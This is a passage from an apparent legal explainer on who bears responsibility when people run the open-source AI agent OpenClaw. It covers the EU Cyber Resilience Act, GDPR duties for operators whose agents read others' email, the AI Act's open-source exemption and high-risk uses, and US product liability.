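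A company doesn't become the supplier by employing a maintainer such as Steinberger or by paying for development. OpenAI's position would be weaker if it published OpenClaw itself, because setup checks for a ChatGPT subscription and a regulator could ask whether the free program helps sell a paid service. That argument is much harder to make when an independent foundation controls the releases.

In the Commission's view, if Eva's foundation sold an edition with support included, it would be the manufacturer of that edition and the steward of the free one. The recitals exempt open-source development by not-for-profit organisations that spend all their earnings on not-for-profit aims. This exemption probably covers the development work and not every sale, but the wording leaves room for the foundation to argue otherwise.

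In the last stage, a company runs the assistant on its own servers and charges €15 a month. If customers use it only through a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't apply, because the company hasn't supplied software for them to run. If they have to install the company's phone app, the app is a product under the Act, and the hosted agent is part of that product if the app can't perform one of its functions without the agent.

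This result is odd, because a hosted agent can hold the same email and passwords as one on a laptop. Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, sets security duties for many medium-sized and large cloud providers, but a small company may fall outside both laws. The Product Liability Directive has no such gap, because it treats a hosted program as a product. The company would therefore have a financial reason to prevent the harms the directive covers, even if no regulator checked its security in advance.

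### The people in the inbox

An operator whose agent handles other people's data has legal duties of her own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller is usually the person or company running the agent. A program's author is not normally a controller if the program never sends him any data.

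The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and the mother's family calendar almost certainly qualifies. But if she also works as a private tutor and lets the same agent read emails from her pupils' parents, she is a controller for that work. She has to take appropriate security measures, and if she discovers a data breach, she normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the parents is high, she has to tell them too.

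She can move from one category to the other without any change to the software. She may not notice, because the tutoring messages arrive in the same inbox as the school's.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not cover a woman who had put information about her colleagues on a public web page. Because she had done so deliberately, the case doesn't settle whether the exemption covers a parent who opens a gateway by mistake. The Dutch data protection authority issued a warning about OpenClaw in February 2026, early in the rush of new users.

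On this point, the law is close to the maintainers' view that the operator is responsible. That makes sense for a business, which chooses what to connect and can pay for advice, but it is a heavier burden for a tutor who has never heard the legal term "controller".

### When an assistant becomes a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act has a separate exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited uses, high-risk systems or systems with certain transparency duties, such as those designed to interact directly with people. A company that supplies an agent for writing to strangers may therefore have to design it so that the recipients know they are dealing with an AI, even if the code is open.

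Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends largely on what the system is for. A personal assistant that arranges museum trips is not high-risk, but a system for choosing between job applicants generally is. A company that repurposes a general assistant to rank applicants can become the legal *provider* of a high-risk system, with many of the duties that the original developer would otherwise have. Someone who uses an agent only for personal, non-professional purposes doesn't have the duties that the Act places on business users.

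Companies that develop the underlying models have their own obligations under the AI Act. Steinberger doesn't take these on just because OpenClaw sends requests to their models. A developer who trained and released a model as part of an agent would have to look at both sets of rules.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. An injured person would usually have to sue under state law, and a volunteer who gave away the software would be hard to sue successfully. US sales law generally allows a seller to exclude implied warranties by offering goods "as is", and it is doubtful whether a free download is a sale. Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases.

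American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service. That was an early ruling about a commercial service, so it is a much clearer warning to companies that sell agents than to someone who publishes one for free.

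The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly. A company that advertised a hosted agent as secure while leaving customers' gateways open would be an obvious target. The FTC would be much less likely to pursue a hobbyist who told beginners not to install his program, even if many installed it anyway.
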